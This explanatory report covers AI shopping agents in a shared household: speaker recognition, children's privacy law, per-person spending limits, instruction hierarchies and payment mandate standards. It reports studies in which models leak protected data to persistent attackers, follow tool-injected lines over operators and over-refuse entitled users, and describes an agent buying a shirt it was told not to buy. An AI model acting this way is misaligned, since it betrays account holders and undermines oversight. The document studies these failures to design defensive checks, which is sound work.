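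Even a good detector would raise many false alarms, because fakes are presumably rare in kitchens. If one order in 10,000 used a synthetic voice and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of genuine speech, it would flag about 500 genuine orders for each fake. An agent could reasonably respond to a flag by asking for confirmation on Ana's phone, but not by refusing the order.

For Ana's household, voice cloning is a smaller worry than voices that sound alike. Cloning a voice takes some planning, and most of the people in question can talk to the smart speaker themselves. Cloning matters more for large orders and for outsiders who reach the agent by phone or through an app.

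### The privacy cost of knowing a child's voice

To recognise Cleo by name, the platform has to store a nine-year-old's voiceprint. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires a company to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the service is aimed at children or the company knows that the user is a child. If Ana set up a profile in Cleo's name, the company behind the platform would know that Cleo is a child.

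In May 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department alleged that Amazon had kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely unless a parent asked for their deletion, and that even then it had failed to delete written transcripts from all its databases. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay a $25 million penalty, delete inactive child profiles and stop training its algorithms on data it had to delete.

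The FTC pointed out that children's recordings were valuable to Amazon because children speak differently from adults. Zheng and colleagues' results support this, since the error rate for kindergarteners fell by more than two thirds after the system was trained on other children's speech. Recognising Cleo better therefore requires recordings of many children as well as her own, and a profile that has to be renewed every year requires still more recordings.

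In 2025 the FTC amended the rule that implements COPPA, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The amended rule lists voiceprints as personal information. It also forbids companies from keeping children's data indefinitely and requires them to state in a written policy why they need it and when they will delete it.

The rule has an exception for ordinary voice commands. A company may collect a recording of a child's voice without a parent's consent if it uses the recording only to answer the child's request, deletes it immediately afterwards, and collects no other personal information with it. A platform that also makes a voiceprint from the recording may therefore lose the exception, even if it deletes both within seconds.

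The simplest way to store less is to enrol only the adults and refuse purchases from any other voice. The system would still have to compare Cleo's voice with theirs, but it would not need to keep hers. This would block Cleo's order for game credits about as well as storing a profile of her voice would. However, Ana could not give Cleo a small allowance to spend by voice, which is the main reason for a family to accept the loss of privacy that comes with a profile.

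Adults have some protection as well. Illinois, for example, requires companies to get a person's written consent before collecting a voiceprint, and people can sue companies that do not. A system that makes voiceprints of guests without their consent, in order to reject their instructions, could violate that law.

### Other ways to check

A platform can check things besides the speaker's voice. Each check below establishes a different fact, but people who live together can bypass most of them.

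| Check | What it establishes | Who in the home can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Voice match | The speaker probably is Ana | A relative who sounds like her, on some attempts |
| Spoken code | The speaker knows the code | Anyone who has overheard it |
| Known device nearby | Ana's phone is in or near the house | Anyone, whenever Ana is at home |
| Confirmation on Ana's phone | Someone using the phone approved what it displayed | Cleo if the phone is unlocked, or Ben if he knows its passcode |
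| Passkey | Someone has just unlocked the device that holds Ana's key | Anyone who knows the device's passcode or has registered a face or fingerprint on it |

Family members in the room can hear a spoken code. A four-digit code has 10,000 combinations, so Cleo is unlikely to guess it, but she only needs to hear it once. If she then uses it, the correct code could count against Ana, as the Azur case suggests.

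Ana's phone is at home most evenings, so detecting it there is only weak evidence that she gave an order. Its absence is more informative. If someone orders a console in Ana's name while her phone is at her office, the agent has good reason to wait.

Confirmation on the phone can show Ana the exact item and price before she agrees, which voice cannot do well. That makes it the best match for the Apple order's definition of express informed consent. But it is only as secure as the phone, and many parents let a child use theirs.

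A passkey is a secret cryptographic key stored on a phone or computer, or synchronised between a person's devices. When the platform sends a request, the device checks the user's face, fingerprint or passcode, then signs a reply with the key. Nobody can overhear the key or type it into a fake website. Family members can still share the passcode, and Apple warns that its face recognition is more likely to confuse twins and siblings who look alike. The platform also has to ask for a passkey at each purchase, because a signature made when Ana unlocked the account in the morning can't establish whether she or Cleo placed an order that afternoon.

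How the agent should check who is speaking depends on the price of the order and whether the family can undo it. A voice match is probably enough for $18 of groceries, because a mistake costs little. But the agent should add small orders together, because Amazon's old $20 threshold failed when children split their spending into smaller purchases.

The $60 purchase of game credits should get a stronger check than its price alone would justify, because Cleo can spend the credits before Ana sees the charge. The agent could reasonably ask Ana to approve it on her phone. For the $600 console, the agent could display the item and the total and ask for a passkey, since people rarely buy consoles and are unlikely to mind the extra seconds.

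Two checks are stronger than one, but by less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. Suppose Cleo's voice passes as Ana's 5% of the time, and Ana's phone is unlocked within Cleo's reach 2% of the time. If the two events were independent, both checks would fail once in 1,000 orders. But Cleo can wait until she sees the phone unlocked, and then she only has to pass the voice check, which she does 5% of the time.

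### What a voice match can support

A voice match is strong evidence of who spoke if the sample was long, the profile was recent and nobody else at home sounds similar, but weak evidence if the agent heard one shouted word and accepted it on the fifth attempt. A platform that relies on a match in a dispute should be able to give the score, the threshold and the error rate for relatives, because "the voice was recognised" could describe either case.

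However accurately the agent recognises speakers, it still has to look up what Ana has allowed each person to buy. Amazon's option of accepting purchases only from recognised voices would exclude the visitor, but it would not stop Ben, whose voice is recognised, from ordering a console without permission.

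## Setting each person's limits and making the agent keep them

So far Ana has kept most of her rules in her head. Ben buys the food, Cleo has to ask, and the carer shops for Ana's mother. The agent can apply these rules only if Ana writes them down, and a bank or judge can then check a disputed order against them. Ana could write them as follows, with amounts that are only examples.

| Person | May buy without further approval | Limit per order | Limit per month | Anything else |
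|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Anything except downloads and game credits | $100 | None | She approves it on her phone, with a passkey above $300 |
| Ben | Food and household goods | $150 | $700 | The agent asks Ana |
| Cleo | Game credits and children's books | $5 | $10 | The agent asks Ana |
| Ana's mother | Food and toiletries | $40 | $120 | The agent asks Ana |
| Carer | Food for Ana's mother, delivered to the house | $40 | $250 | The agent asks Ana; permission ends with the job |
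| Visitor or unknown voice | Nothing | $0 | $0 | The agent saves the item to a list for Ana |

The three orders then come out as follows.

| Person | $18 of groceries | $60 of game credits | $600 console |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Buy | Ana approves on her phone | Ana approves with a passkey |
| Ben | Buy | Ask Ana | Ask Ana |
| Cleo | Ask Ana | Ask Ana | Ask Ana |
| Ana's mother | Buy | Ask Ana | Ask Ana |
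| Carer | Buy, if the food is for Ana's mother | Ask Ana | Ask Ana |
| Visitor or unknown voice | Save for Ana | Save for Ana | Save for Ana |

Suppose an order costs a, the person's limits are L per order and M per month, and this month's orders already come to S. The agent buys without asking only if the table allows that kind of product, a ≤ L, and S + a ≤ M. If Ben has spent $690 this month, $18 of groceries would take him to $708, which is over his monthly limit, so the agent asks Ana. S has to include orders the shop has not charged yet. Otherwise Ben could be at $670, place two $18 orders within a minute, and have both approved, for a total of $706. The monthly limit also fixes the weakness in Amazon's old $20 threshold, because Cleo can't get past her $10 monthly limit by splitting up her purchases.

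The kinds of goods a person may buy are harder to define than the amount they may spend. Many supermarkets sell gift cards, and a $60 gift card for a game is not food, even if it's part of a grocery order. So the agent should check each item in the basket, and ask when it can't tell what something is.

Ana also has to decide what the agent should do when she doesn't answer a request for approval. For most purchases, it shouldn't buy anything until she answers. But if she is on a plane and her mother has run out of food, somebody else needs to be able to approve an order above the carer's limit. Ana could let Ben approve food orders up to $100 in her place. Anyone should be able to lower their own limit, but only Ana should be able to raise one.

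### What families could set in late 2026

Amazon's controls mainly determine whose voice can place an order. According to Amazon's *Turn Alexa Voice Purchasing On or Off*, the account holder can use the Alexa app to switch voice purchasing off or limit it to recognised family members. She can also choose which of them may buy. Amazon documents no setting that would limit Ben to food or to $150 an order.

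The recognised-voices setting also has a large gap. According to Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa*, it does not cover Amazon Pay transactions or digital purchases such as Kindle books, Audible, Prime Video and Alexa skills (add-on apps for the speaker). Ana could use it to stop the visitor from ordering milk, but it would not stop the visitor from buying a Kindle book. If Cleo bought her credits inside a skill or through Amazon Pay, the setting presumably would not cover them either.

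Tom's Guide's *My kids bought 'Extreme Fart Extension' for Alexa+* describes a similar case from one Black Friday, when a journalist's young children ordered a skill by voice and it began playing on every Alexa device in the house within seconds. The article gives no price, and some skills are free, so the order may have cost the family nothing.

Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* describes a four-digit spoken code, which the account holder turns on under "Purchase Confirmation". Amazon mentions only one code, so if Ana gives it to Ben to buy groceries, he can presumably also use it to buy a console.

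Children's profiles are stricter. Amazon disables voice shopping for any child whose profile the speaker recognises, according to Amazon's *Discover entertainment and education parents can trust with Alexa*. If the speaker fails to recognise Cleo, it treats her as an unknown voice, and Ana is protected only if she has also excluded unknown voices. On child profiles in the Amazon Kids service, parents can instead let children send requests for apps and in-app purchases, according to Amazon's *What are Parent Purchase Approvals?*. That is close to "ask Ana", but it doesn't cover groceries or consoles.

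Adults whom Ana invites to share her Alexa account get much more power. They can manage shared features, including voice purchasing, according to Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App*. If that includes the purchase controls, Ben could remove the restrictions on him. Amazon does not let the owner invite children's profiles.

Ben could have his own Amazon account instead. But Amazon says adults in an Amazon Family must share their wallets to share Prime benefits, including Alexa+, so they would still share cards even with separate accounts.

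Apple and Google offer closer equivalents to "ask Ana", but only in their own stores. When a child asks to buy an app or make an in-app purchase, Apple's Ask to Buy sends the request to a parent's device, where the parent approves or declines it. Google has similar approvals for purchases through Google Play's billing system. Either could handle Cleo's credits if she bought them in that company's store, but not an order that Ben or the carer places with a supermarket.

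General-purpose AI agents tend to ask one person to approve every purchase. Before ChatGPT Wallet pays, the user reviews the shop, the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan, according to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026). OpenAI is gradually offering the wallet to adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. Stripe's wallet Link, which Meta's Muse uses, also requires a face or fingerprint scan for each purchase and does not accept a password instead. These checks protect Ana well, but she would have to approve every carton of milk that Ben or the carer ordered.

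Ana can get fairly close to her table by combining these tools. She could let only herself and Ben buy by voice, keep a code that she alone knows for times when Ben is away, and give the carer a prepaid card loaded with $250 a month. The prepaid card is probably the best of these controls because it works even if the agent makes a mistake.

### Who applies the table

A platform can enforce Ana's table in the payment software, which checks each order against fixed limits before releasing any money. Or it can give the table to the language model as text and rely on the model to follow it.

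Fixed checks give the same result every time, and no story from Cleo can change it. They also leave a simple record of which rule applied. But they can't take an order's purpose into account. A check that allows the carer $40 of food would also allow $40 of baby formula, which Ana's mother is unlikely to need. A check on Ben's spending would stop him at $151 on Christmas Eve, even if Ana obviously wanted him to buy the dinner.

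A language model could notice both. It could also tell whether Ana meant "buy it" seriously or was repeating a line from the television. But the same flexibility lets people talk it into things, because a helpful assistant takes context like "Mum said I could" into account.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

Both companies publish rules on whose instructions their models should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's fixed rules first, then OpenAI's system messages, instructions from the developer that built the product, the user's instructions, and finally default guidelines. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher level.

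Within one level of authority, a later message replaces an earlier one. This works when one person changes her mind, but it would work poorly on a shared speaker that treats the whole family as a single user. If Ana says at breakfast that nobody is to buy games, and Cleo asks for credits at four o'clock, Cleo's request would override Ana's rule. The platform can avoid this by sending Ana's table in the developer's message, which outranks anything the family says to the speaker. It also has to tell the model who is talking so that the model can find the right row.

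OpenAI's ranking puts all users at one level, with no separate rank for an account holder. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) lists updates in December 2025 and August 2026 that mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the model's description of its own abilities. Neither announcement mentions users with different powers.

OpenAI's closest rule covers agreed limits for agents. Before the model acts, it and the user should settle what it may do, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. OpenAI suggests recording this in a form software can check, with fields such as a maximum cost and a latest time. Only the original user or developer can approve a wider scope. If Ana agreed to $40 of groceries, Cleo could not raise that to $100, provided the platform could tell Ana and Cleo apart. OpenAI also warns that people may approve everything out of habit if limits are too narrow, which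 is a good reason for Ana to give Ben a limit of $150 instead of $15.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its Claude models, also distinguishes Anthropic, "operators" (businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though operators can't remove certain user protections. The constitution deals more directly with shared use. If an operator explains which users have authority over what, Claude should generally respect that, so one person might control a project's design and another its budget. That fits Ana's table well, but the operator still has to supply the table. Claude should also be more suspicious of requests to loosen a restriction than of requests to be careful, which would let Ben lower a limit more easily than raise it.

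Both companies tell their models to treat instructions found in web pages, documents and forwarded messages as information, not as orders. A model that follows this rule won't add a warranty just because a shop's website contains an instruction to add one. The rule is harder to apply when a user gives a text authority. Suppose Ana tells the agent to buy everything on the family's shared shopping list, and Cleo has added a console. Under OpenAI's rules, the model may follow instructions in a text if the user clearly meant it to and the risk is low, but should ask when the consequences could be serious. The agent may therefore buy the milk on the list, but should ask Ana before buying the console. A platform that recorded who added each item could also check the console against Cleo's limits.

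OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, so these documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. Finding out how the models actually behave requires testing.

### How reliably models keep to a ranking

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on serving several people at once. In one exercise, simulated colleagues of different ranks sent requests, some of which conflicted. The model had to choose which requests to accept, then carry those out while meeting simple conditions such as a word limit. Strong models chose well, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 97.3 out of 100 for its choices and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each scoring 96.9.

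Conflicts between requests made the models less accurate at carrying them out. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% on compatible requests to 86.8% on conflicting ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86% to 62%. The failures include broken word limits, so these figures don't measure how often a model would let the wrong person spend money.

A second exercise more closely resembles guarding a stored card. The model had to protect confidential information, such as salaries, that only certain people were allowed to see, while others tried to get it by claiming permission, applying pressure or playing a role. Claude Sonnet 5's score for keeping the information private fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost everything private, but scored only 60.4 for answering people who were entitled to the information. If they handled a household's card the same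 way, Claude would gradually give in to a persistent child, and GPT would often refuse to buy Ben's groceries.

Leaks also depended on who else was in the conversation. GPT-5.2 leaked no protected details when legitimate users were present, but did so in 32% of cases when it was alone with an attacker. The effect varied between models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted more strongly when it was alone with the attacker. A platform therefore can't assume that a model it tested with the whole family present will behave the same way when Cleo uses it alone.

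Putting a clear written policy, such as Ana's table, in the model's instructions might help or hurt, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues gave four models a verified list of each person's identity and rank, with a procedure for settling conflicts. Accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the changes for the other two were within the margin of error.

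The researchers also tried removing every request from lower-ranked people before the model saw it. GPT-4o-mini improved by 15.3 points, but Qwen3-30B did no better and perhaps slightly worse. They suggest that the filter can remove context the model needs. This is not strong evidence against fixed payment checks, because with those the model still receives everyone's requests and the software blocks only the payment.

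Agents follow ranked instructions less reliably when there are more ranks. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models on 853 tasks whose instructions had numbered priorities, with up to twelve levels. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed 42.7% of the tasks correctly. GPT-5.4 completed 39.4%, although its predecessor GPT-5 had scored above 99% on tests with only two levels.

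A single mistake failed the whole task. GPT-5.4 passed 60.9% of the coding tasks when it reasoned at length, and each task contained about six instructions that it had to obey. If its mistakes were independent, it obeyed about 92% of the individual instructions, because 0.92 multiplied by itself six times is about 0.61. That is far better than 60.9%, but a payment limit that fails 8% of the time is still a weak one.

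The way the researchers wrote the ranks also changed the results. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the coding tasks fell by 8.4 points when a larger number meant a higher priority instead of a lower one. When Zhang and colleagues changed the numbers slightly but kept their order, at least 8% of results switched between pass and fail in five of six models. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. Even so, Ana would not expect Cleo's chances of buying a console to depend on whether the platform numbered her 4 or 5.

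The order of instructions can matter more than their source. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 openly available models on 1,080 scenarios with conflicting instructions, such as different places to save a file. They changed only where the instructions appeared, not their wording. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models that followed either one chose the first 72% to 95% of the time. When the two were in separate messages, they chose the first 23% to 63% of the time.

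A platform would naturally put Ana's table at the start of the system message. When a policy placed there conflicted with later instructions, all twelve Qwen models followed the later instructions most of the time. OpenAI's two open models followed the policy in more than half of the cases where they acted. In one example, a Qwen model followed a line that a software tool had returned instead of the operator, the user and a saved note.

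Laddha and colleagues found that when the models followed one of two conflicting instructions, at most 2.9% of their replies mentioned the conflict or expressed doubt. Ana would therefore usually see only the finished order.

None of these studies involved real purchases or tested the strongest models of late 2026. Laddha and colleagues used fairly small models, and a choice between two file locations gives a model little reason to be careful. Newer models probably do better, but when a mistake can cost $600, the platform needs a check that doesn't depend on the model being right.

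### Combining the two

Yang and colleagues conclude that shared assistants need authorisation checks outside the model. The best arrangement seems to be one in which the model interprets the order, the payment software applies the table, and the model can make the outcome stricter but never looser. An order would go through these steps:

1. The voice recogniser labels the speaker. The model can read the label but can't change it.
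2. The model turns the request into an order with a product, a quantity and a shop.
3. The payment software gets the final price and the type of product from the shop, so that it doesn't have to trust the model's description.
4. The software finds the speaker's row and checks the product, the order limit and the monthly total.
5. The software decides to buy, to ask Ana or to refuse. If the model has doubts, it can change "buy" to "ask", but it can't change "ask" to "buy".
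6. After a purchase, the software adds the amount to the monthly total and sends Ana a receipt.

If Cleo says that her mother has agreed to the $60 credits, the model may well accept this, but the software will still send the question to Ana's phone because Cleo's order is over $5. If the carer orders baby formula, the amount is within the limit, but the model can suggest asking Ana. Neither the software nor the model would catch a carer who takes home $18 of ordinary groceries. The monthly limit caps that loss at $250 a month, and Ana may notice it from the receipts.

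The table also limits the damage when the recogniser misidentifies a voice. If it mistakes Cleo for Ben, she can order food but no credits. If it mistakes her for Ana, she can repeatedly order up to $100 of almost anything physical. Ana's voice limit is therefore the most important number in the table, and Ana should probably add a monthly limit too.

Fixed checks still depend on good information. A shop may label a gift card as groceries, or may not supply a product type, in which case the software should ask. Ana can also set a second limit on the card, through her bank or by using a virtual card for one purchase. That would protect her from a fault in the platform's software and from anyone who changes the table without her knowledge. She would still need signed mandates to show a later reader what she had approved.

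### Carers with a power of attorney

A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorises another to manage her money or property. If Ana's mother signed one authorising the carer, it would cover only the mother's money, so the carer could not use it to demand a higher limit on Ana's card. The mother's card should have its own table. The platform should read the power of attorney before setting up that table, because the document may cover only certain bills or require two people to act together.

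The carer would also have to spend the mother's money for her benefit. Taking home the $18 of groceries would breach that duty.

Ana can delete the carer's row on her own account at any time, but only her mother can revoke the power of attorney, and only while she has the mental capacity. Her mother should send the revocation to the bank and the platform as well as to the carer, because many American states protect a company that relies on a power of attorney in good faith without knowing that it has ended. If her mother has lost capacity and Ana suspects theft, Ana may have to ask a court to remove the carer's powers, and she can warn the bank and the platform in the meantime.

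### An account holder who loses capacity

Suppose Ana herself develops dementia. Under the Restatement of Agency, the ordinary permission she gave Ben ends once he has notice that she has lost capacity. That includes any informal arrangement for him to buy food, even though the family still needs it. A durable power of attorney would remain in force, so Ana would do well to sign one while she still has capacity, and to decide who should take over the table.

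The agent might be the first to see signs of trouble, such as the same kettle ordered four times in a week. It should ask about the fourth order but not conclude that Ana has lost capacity. A person may be able to make some decisions and not others, and English law presumes that adults have capacity and does not treat an unwise choice as proof that they lack it. If the agent wrongly decided that Ana lacked capacity, a competent woman would lose control of her own money.

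A passkey wouldn't help here, because it would correctly confirm that Ana had approved each kettle. She could set better safeguards in advance, such as requiring a two-day delay before any limit goes up and naming a friend whom the agent may alert about repeated orders. Once she can no longer make these decisions, someone with a power of attorney or a court order has to reduce or withdraw permissions for her. Platforms need staff who can read those documents, since a family member who only knows the passcode may have no right to act.

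### A partner who controls the money

A permission table can also help one partner control the other. If Ben held the account, he could set Ana's limit to zero, read every order and make her ask for shampoo. Since 2021, the legal definition of domestic abuse in England and Wales has included economic abuse, which covers behaviour that seriously restricts a person's ability to use money or obtain goods. The software can't distinguish such abuse from a strict budget that both partners agreed to.

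Amazon's setup advice can lead a family to give control to the wrong person. It suggests that a family putting all its devices under one account choose the account that already has the most devices or routines. That account may belong to whoever likes gadgets rather than whoever earns the money or pays the bills.

Even if the account is Ana's, Ben may stand beside her and force her to approve a purchase. Every check would succeed, because she used her own passkey. Stronger authentication may hurt her later, since it makes a forced approval look voluntary.

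A good system normally tells people when their limits change, but in this case announcing on the kitchen speaker that permission has been withdrawn could provoke an abusive partner. Ana should be able to pause purchases quietly, from a device Ben doesn't use, and to open her own account with a private order history without anyone's permission. If Ben can see the Alexa app or her email, she may be safer calling the bank from someone else's phone and leaving the speaker's settings alone until she has somewhere safe to go.

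### Someone who moves out

If Ben simply moves out, Ana can be more open about ending his access. She should tell him that he may no longer order, delete his row and his voice profile, sign his phone out of the account and change the spoken code. If they shared wallets through an Amazon Family, she has to end that too. If Ben takes a speaker with him, he could still order through Ana's account until she removes the speaker from it.

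Deleting a person should also cancel all their pending purchases, which are easy to overlook. Otherwise, if Ben told the agent in October to buy a console when the price fell below $500, and the price fell in January, the agent could buy it even though he had been deleted. Similarly, when a customer disconnects an agent from Link, the agent can't request new cards, and its outstanding requests and virtual cards expire.

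Ana should also ask her card issuer for a new card number. She should then check which card the speaker has stored, because card networks can automatically pass the new number to companies that kept the old one.

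## Giving merchants and banks proof of the instruction

Ana's table protects her only while the platform applies it. A separate shop and the card issuer may never see the table, in which case they can't tell when an order breaks one of her limits. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. A fourth order in the month may exceed the limit even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong.

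The shop and the issuer both have reason to want evidence of what Ana allowed. The issuer has to decide whether to approve the payment. If Ana later disputes the charge, the shop may lose the money, and the issuer has to decide whether to believe her. The agent's account is poor evidence because the agent may have caused the problem.

The payment industry's answer is the mandate, a digitally signed record of what a user allowed an agent to buy. Software computes the signature from the record and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the signature was made with that secret key and whether the record has changed since.

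### Two mandates for one purchase

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in September 2025. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, said in April that it would draw on the protocol to develop common standards. In July, Lumar (2026), a vendor that tracks such standards, listed early pilots of AP2 but no verified production use by an outside company. The shop and the platform must both support the mandates, at least under UCP, a companion standard for agent checkouts.

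The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2 of AP2, in which the user approves two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card. It goes to the merchant's payment processor, any card network involved, and the "credential provider", the wallet or other company that supplies the card details.

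The user approves both on a "trusted surface", such as a screen in a phone app or wallet. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires this screen to run on ordinary fixed code, with no language model. The designers treat the shopping agent as a potential attacker because they assume that nobody can reliably prevent hidden instructions from hijacking a model.

The signature can come from either Ana or the agent's maker. Ana may have a credential on her phone, perhaps from her bank, that signs in her name. Or the maker may sign with its own key after she gives her approval on its screen. A merchant that checks the maker's signature is trusting the maker's word that Ana agreed.

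### Cleo's $60 order

Suppose Ana's speaker and the game shop both use AP2, and Ana's phone holds her signing key. Cleo has secretly learned the phone's passcode. She asks the speaker to buy $60 of credits while Ana is in the garden.

1. The agent finds the credits, and the shop returns a cart with its own signature, which commits it to supply them for $60.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate containing that cart, and a Payment Mandate for 6,000 cents from Ana's card. Both include a hash, a short code that software computes from the cart, so nobody can attach the payment to a different cart.
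3. Ana's phone displays the purchase. Cleo enters the passcode, and the phone signs both mandates.
4. The credential provider checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment token, a substitute for the card number that is tied to this purchase.
5. The shop checks that the Checkout Mandate matches its current cart, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to the same cart.
6. The issuer, which may also receive the Payment Mandate, approves the charge. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

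Every check succeeds, and every record is accurate. They prove that the key on Ana's phone signed for these credits, at this price, from this shop. They don't prove that Ana was holding the phone or show who spoke in the kitchen, because neither mandate has a standard field for the speaker. AP2 defines the user as "the human initiating the task and providing financial authority", but here Cleo initiated the task and Ana's card provided the financial authority.

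The evidence is even weaker if the platform signs. AP2 mentions a biometric check as one way to authenticate the user but doesn't require a particular method. The signature might therefore be based on a tap on the kitchen screen, which anyone could have made.

The mandates would be much more useful in some other disputes. If the shop had charged $60 for a $15 pack, the signed cart would show the mistake. If Ana had only asked the price of the console and the agent had tried to buy it, there would have been no mandate for the purchase, and a shop that followed the protocol would have refused the order.

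### Orders placed while Ana is away

Ana can't approve a final cart if she wants the agent to wait for a price to fall, so she signs "open" mandates that set conditions instead. The checkout conditions can list acceptable shops and products. The payment conditions can limit the amount, payee, card, dates, how often the agent may buy, and the total it may spend.

The open mandates also contain the agent's public key. When the agent finds a suitable cart, it signs "closed" mandates for that cart with its own key and presents them along with Ana's open ones. The merchant checks the cart against her conditions on shops and products, and the credential provider checks the payment against her financial limits. If either can't tell whether a condition has been met, it can ask Ana to approve the purchase herself.

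These checks would stop Cleo if Ana had approved only a list of groceries for up to $40, because the credits aren't groceries and cost more than $40. But anyone who can persuade the agent can get it to make a purchase that Ana's conditions allow. Suppose Ana approved a $60 pack of credits as a birthday present and forgot to set an earliest date. Cleo could persuade the agent to buy it a week early, and the record would look as if the purchase had gone as Ana planned.

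Version 0.2 would also be awkward for a family's weekly shopping. Its standard condition for goods lists individual product codes, so Ana can't write "food", and one list can't cover several checkouts. A payment mandate with a monthly frequency allows only one purchase a month. To let Ben spend $700 a month across several orders, Ana would need to create a new "on demand" mandate with a $700 budget each month. The limit on a single payment is supposed to be a whole number of cents, but one of AP2's own examples gives it as 100.50, and a program that mistakenly read Ben's $150 limit as 150 cents would refuse almost everything he ordered.

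AP2 recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and those in its examples last one hour. It also advises agents to let users manage their active mandates, but it doesn't define a message for notifying every merchant and wallet that Ana has withdrawn one. Until the mandate expires, she therefore depends mainly on the agent to stop using it.

### Visa, Mastercard and EMVCo

Visa does more of the checking in its own network. Companies that supply agents must register, and Visa checks an agent's signature when the agent asks for card details. The cardholder sets up a passkey on her device and uses it to approve her instructions. According to Visa, the network then checks that the agent's request for card details matches the approved instruction and that the merchant's charge matches that request. If Ana approved $60 at the game shop, a $600 charge from an electronics shop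 should fail.

Visa lets the user change or cancel an instruction. In the interface of CyberSource, a payment company that Visa owns, the agent sends the cancellation, so Ana would still need the agent to pass on her change of mind. The agent has to send it before anyone has used the card details.

Mastercard's equivalent is Verifiable Intent, which it developed with Google and published in March 2026. Mastercard planned to build it into Agent Pay, its programme for agent purchases, according to The Paypers. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* describes the specification as a draft, version 0.1. The card issuer signs one layer, which ties a person to a card for about a year, and the user signs another, which contains her instructions and limits, according to a summary by the Legal Context Protocol. The user has to pass a biometric check before the agent can complete a purchase, the FIDO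 Alliance reports. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's technology chief, says companies use AP2 to share a user's permission and Verifiable Intent to prove it.

A signed document doesn't change when Ana changes her mind, and it can't show how much of Ben's $700 is already spent. Neither company can fix this by improving the signature. EMVCo (2026), the card industry's technical standards body, published a draft framework on September 1 aimed at this problem. It proposes "Intent Services", a shared record where merchants, issuers and others could register a consumer's instruction and look up its current state before, during and after a payment. If Ben bought $400 of food at one shop and tried to spend another $400 at a second, the second shop could find out that only $300 was left.

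| Scheme | What identifies the agent | What identifies the user | Where the limits are | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP2, version 0.2 | Its key, which an open mandate names | A credential on her device, or the platform's word | Conditions in the signed mandates | Expiry, or the agent's own controls |
| Visa | Registration and a signature | A passkey on her device | An approved instruction that Visa compares with each payment | The user changes or cancels the instruction |
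| Mastercard | Registration | The issuer's credential and a biometric check | An instruction that the user signs | The issuer's credential lasts about a year |
| EMVCo draft | Possible later work | Existing credentials | A shared record of the instruction | A change to the shared record |

EMVCo is also drafting a standard for digital credentials that cardholders could use to authenticate payments, and asked for comments on it in June. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa jointly own EMVCo, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* (2026), so its proposals have a good chance of being widely adopted, though this may take a while. Comments on the September draft closed at the end of that month, and the draft places no duty on anyone. Eric Grover, a payments consultant, warned in Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in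 Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026) that agreement between rival networks is "notoriously slow and highly political".

### Connecting the record to a person

A fresh confirmation on Ana's phone is the easiest improvement, because AP2 already lets a merchant or wallet request one. If the phone required Ana's fingerprint, with no passcode option, Cleo could no longer approve the order as she did above.

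The platform could also record whose voice it recognised. AP2's Payment Mandate has an optional field for "risk data", which could hold a note that the voice matched Cleo's profile, with the score and the threshold. AP2 doesn't standardise what goes into this field, so an issuer might not know how to read it. The trusted surface collects the data when it creates a mandate, which for an open mandate would be when Ana signed it on Monday. Cleo spoke to the agent on Thursday, so the platform would need to add a separate record for her request.

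Third, Ana could sign a separate mandate for each member of the family. Ben's would allow $150 an order at the supermarket, and Cleo's would allow $5 at the game shop. AP2 lets the agent choose which mandate to present, so this works only if fixed software makes that choice from the speaker's label. Otherwise Cleo could get the model to use Ben's. The platform could also give the agent on Ben's phone its own key, and Ana could name that key in his mandate. The kitchen speaker then couldn't use Ben's mandate.

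These measures work best together. If Cleo's mandate blocks the $60 order and Ana then approves it with her fingerprint, the record shows that Cleo asked and Ana agreed. The record could still be wrong if the recogniser mistook Cleo for someone else, but it would give a bank much better evidence than a signature alone.

### Whether the records help the account holder

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), the researcher Aashis Luitel describes a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer can show an order from the customer's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction, and the customer still has to pay for the shirt.

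AP2 would prevent some versions of this. An instruction to search doesn't create a mandate to buy, so a shop that required one would refuse the order. But if the agent still held an open mandate from last week that allowed a shirt at that price, the purchase would go through.

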